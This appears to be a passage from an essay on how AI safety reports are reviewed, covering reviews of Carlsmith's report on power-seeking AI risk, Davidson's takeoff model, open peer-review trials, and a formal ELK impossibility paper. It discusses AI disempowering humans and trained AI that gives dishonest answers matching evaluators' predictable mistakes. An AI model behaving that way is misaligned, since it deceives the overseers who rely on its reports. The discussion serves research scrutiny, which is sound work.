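Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also released a long draft as a public Google Doc. His report, "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?", breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and assigns each a probability, giving a product of about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked particular people for written reviews rather than relying on comments from whoever happened to read the draft.

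Carlsmith links to twelve reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Ten are by named reviewers, including Soares, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace. The other two are by an anonymous software engineer and an anonymous academic computer scientist. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. The forecasting company Good Judgment later collected reviews from 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, with funding from Open Philanthropy.

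Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told reviewers to email their answers to a staff member other than Carlsmith. Carlsmith would see the answers by default, but reviewers could send anything private separately. Reviewers had to say whether the project made sense, summarise the main argument, say what seemed unclear or unconvincing, and give rough probabilities for the premises.

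Asking for a summary is an easy way to find misreadings. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, summarized Carlsmith's argument stage by stage, and Carlsmith replied that this was basically what he had meant. In the ELK thread, by contrast, Dai's misreading came to light only because he happened to post it.

Garfinkel also said he didn't have a clear idea of what "permanent disempowerment" of humanity would look like. He asked whether it would include a world run by emulated human minds. Carlsmith said this depended on whether the emulations counted as human and how intentional the transition had been, and he conceded that some versions were edge cases for his definition. The definition is central to the report because it determines which outcomes the probabilities cover.

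Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) made a broader objection. He argued that misaligned agents such as companies and states already exist, that competition keeps them in check, and that a misaligned AI would face the same pressure from other AIs. Carlsmith replied that competition among humans has not helped chimpanzees, and that AIs could hold one another in check while people lost their influence over all of them. The two still disagreed, but readers can see that the dispute is over whether humans and the tools they control would stay competitive.

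A table lists the reviewers' overall probabilities. Thorstad's was 0.00002% and Soares's was above 77%. If a journal had just accepted the paper, its readers would not have known that competent people disagreed this much. The table also marks where one of the anonymous reviewers may have misunderstood a premise.

Some of the exchanges continued in public. Carlsmith admitted that he had read one of Daniel Kokotajlo's premises too quickly and misunderstood it, and said he would edit his reply. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied out to 0.4%, because he would have predicted a couple of percent. He thought splitting the argument into so many steps might have lowered the number. Soares and Kokotajlo had raised the same worry, and the superforecasters' questionnaire included a new question about it.

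These reviews weren't fully independent, because Open Philanthropy employed the author and chose the reviewers, and Garfinkel had already seen earlier drafts. But outsiders know who most of the reviewers were and can judge their independence for themselves.

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates how quickly AI could go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson thanks 27 people for feedback, among them Christiano and Cotra, but doesn't show who gave a full review and who made only a passing remark. His questionnaire, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, is more useful because he first asked which sections the reviewer had read. One reviewer listed the summaries, two sections, a mathematical description and the interactive model, and had skimmed the rest.

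That reviewer graded each criticism by severity. One of the most serious concerned the "FLOP gap", which is how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, it takes to train an AI that can do every cognitive task than one that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much. The reviewer pointed out that several of his lines of evidence gave only a minimum, and that he seemed to be averaging them. If the gap is at least 10 by one argument and at least 10,000 by another, it is at least 10,000, and an average would be too low.

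Davidson also asked whether the report was safe to publish, and whether he could publish the answers and the reviewer's name. It is best to ask permission at this stage, because reviewers may hesitate to release candid comments they wrote in private.

Reviews like these take a lot of work. An engineer who worked on the model recalled that Davidson spent a year adding features, dealing with feedback and checking the results before publication. Reviewers also have limited time. Ryan Greenblatt noted that he had spent around three hours on his review of a similar economic model by the research group Epoch AI, and had skipped or skimmed some sections. Every reviewer should include a note like this.

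### Open invitations in other fields

*Nature* tested whether scientists would comment on papers if the journal invited everyone to do so. From June to September 2006, authors whose papers had passed the editors' first screening could post them on a public server while referees reviewed them as usual. Anyone could comment, but they had to sign their comments. The journal promoted the trial on its home page and by email, and editors approached scientists who might be interested in particular papers.

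Authors agreed to take part for 71 of the 1,369 papers that went out for review. Campbell reports that 33 of those papers received no comments. The other 38 received 92 comments, 49 of them on just eight papers. The site had about 5,600 page views a week, so the shortage of comments wasn't due to a lack of interest.

The editors scored each comment from 1 to 5 for technical value and again for editorial value, which covered what it added on context and significance. A 5 meant that the comment had influenced the decision beyond what the referees said. No comment got a 5 and only four got a 4. The average technical score was 1.8, below the level for valid minor points. But ten of the 14 authors who received comments and answered a survey found them at least somewhat useful.

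The scoring put commenters at a disadvantage because the editors already had referees' reports to compare their comments with. People also had little reason to comment. One neuroscientist wrote under the results that he had read two of the papers hoping to comment. He knew the authors and didn't mind criticising them in public, but writing a useful comment would have taken far more time than ordinary reading, and he couldn't see what it would count for.

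PubMed Commons ran for longer. The US National Institutes of Health launched it in 2013 so that researchers could comment on articles in PubMed, its index of biomedical literature. According to NCBI's *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued* (2018), it closed after people had commented on only 6,000 of 28 million articles. That is about one in 4,700, though the total includes decades of old papers that few people would want to discuss. In a dissertation on the service, Farabough (2021) counted 7,629 comments by 1,551 people.

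Commenters on PubMed Commons needed a publication record and had to use their real names. Mike Tatham, a biochemist who had posted two comments, wrote under the closure notice that commenting by name took some courage, because the people a scientist criticises may later review that scientist's papers and grant applications. *RIP PubMed commons* (Jefferson and Doshi, 2018) reports that PubPeer, a rival site that allows anonymous comments, had about 54,000 comments by then. Anonymity may explain part of the difference in numbers, but the two sites also differed in other ways.

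The ELK announcement drew 91 comments, while the most discussed paper in *Nature*'s trial drew ten. ARC had asked for questions and promised answers, and its intended readers already argued on LessWrong every day. Many users there write under pseudonyms, which removes some of the risk Tatham described. The prize solved the neuroscientist's problem by paying people for their time, but only for new strategies and counterexamples.

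Public criticism can also be awkward in a small field. ARC was hiring when it released the report, and one of the report's authors worked for a major funder of AI safety research. A junior researcher might reasonably have hesitated to post a harsh review under their own name. There is no evidence that anyone held back for this reason, but such hesitation would probably leave little evidence.

### Where alignment researchers can get a review now

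Alignment researchers can submit to machine learning conferences such as ICLR, where one of ARC's later papers appeared, or to journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. ICLR and *Transactions* both post the referees' reports and the authors' replies online, so outsiders can see what the referees asked.

The ELK report would be a poor fit for a conference. ICLR, for example, limits the main text to about ten pages, so ARC would have had to cut most of the rounds between builder and breaker or move them to an appendix, which referees don't have to read. A journal that accepts long papers would suit it better, but finding referees for a 250,000-character report would still be hard.

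Posting a paper on arXiv isn't a substitute for review. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as it announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. This limit doesn't affect someone who writes one long report a year.

### A precise version of the problem

Researchers can also test an informal argument by trying to state it formally. Friedl, Ward and colleagues did this for ELK in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), using causal influence diagrams. These are networks whose arrows show what affects what, with separate nodes for chance events, the AI's decisions and the score it gets in training. The score can depend only on what the developers can observe.

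One diagram represents the world and another represents what the AI believes about it. This lets Friedl and colleagues separate truth from honesty. Suppose someone asks about a variable Y and the AI answers y. The answer is *truthful* if Y really equals y. It is *honest* if y is the AI's own best guess, which means that for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes),

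with the probabilities taken from the AI's model of the world. Imagine a weather AI that knows its wind gauge has jammed at zero. If it works out from the temperature and rainfall that the day is probably windy, then "windy" is the honest answer, even if the air turns out to be still.

The first theorem is encouraging. In suitable environments, an AI with enough capability and information will always guess correctly, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers can then encourage honesty during training by rewarding correct answers.

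The impossibility result concerns behavior outside training. Suppose an engineer correctly labels all the training code as correct or faulty, but would miss a subtle bug in later code. A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable AIs could then produce either an honest AI or one that predicts the engineer's labels. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every AI that gets the best possible score is dishonest.

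Christiano and colleagues had made both arguments in 2021 with the SmartVault. The impossibility result follows from the definitions in a few steps, so most of the new work is in the definitions and conditions. One condition is that the training method doesn't favour any AI over another that is equally capable. Many of the builder's later strategies in the ELK report are meant to make it favour some over others, for example by penalising reporters whose internal computation looks like a human simulator's. The theorem doesn't rule out these strategies, though the paper's title could easily make people think it does. The theorem also doesn't cover how often training would go wrong, which is what Wasil wanted to know.

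Friedl and colleagues also noticed that the ELK report never specifies whether "latent" knowledge is hidden from the humans, the AI or both. They found that every problem in the report arises when the knowledge is hidden from the humans, so the omission does no harm, but a referee might well have asked about it.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the ontology mismatch. If the AI's model has nothing that corresponds to "diamond", it isn't clear what an honest answer about the diamond would be, and they leave that question open. The hardest part of the ELK report therefore still rests on informal argument.

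Other researchers still use the report's vocabulary. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) explains ELK through the direct translator and the human simulator before proposing to train a language model under evaluators of varying quality. The citation shows that the terms are useful, but not that anyone rechecked the report.

### Questions to ask before relying on such a report

1. Who read it before release, and who chose them? Look for at least one person with no job, funding or friendship connecting them to the authors.
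2. Has any reviewer said which sections they read and how long they spent? A general compliment is no evidence about an appendix.
3. What is the strongest objection, and where is the authors' answer? If the answer is only in a comment thread, check whether the text changed too.
4. What did the critics stand to gain? People who can win a prize for new ideas will mostly look for new ideas.
5. Do the favourable reviews vouch for the argument, or for its clarity and influence?
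6. Has anyone proved or tested a version of the main claim? Find out what they had to assume, and whether the part you care about survived.
7. Which claim do you actually need? Someone who only needs the point that honest and dishonest reporters can get the same training score can check the reasoning in a few minutes. Someone who wants to use the test in footnote 99 should work through the mathematics first.
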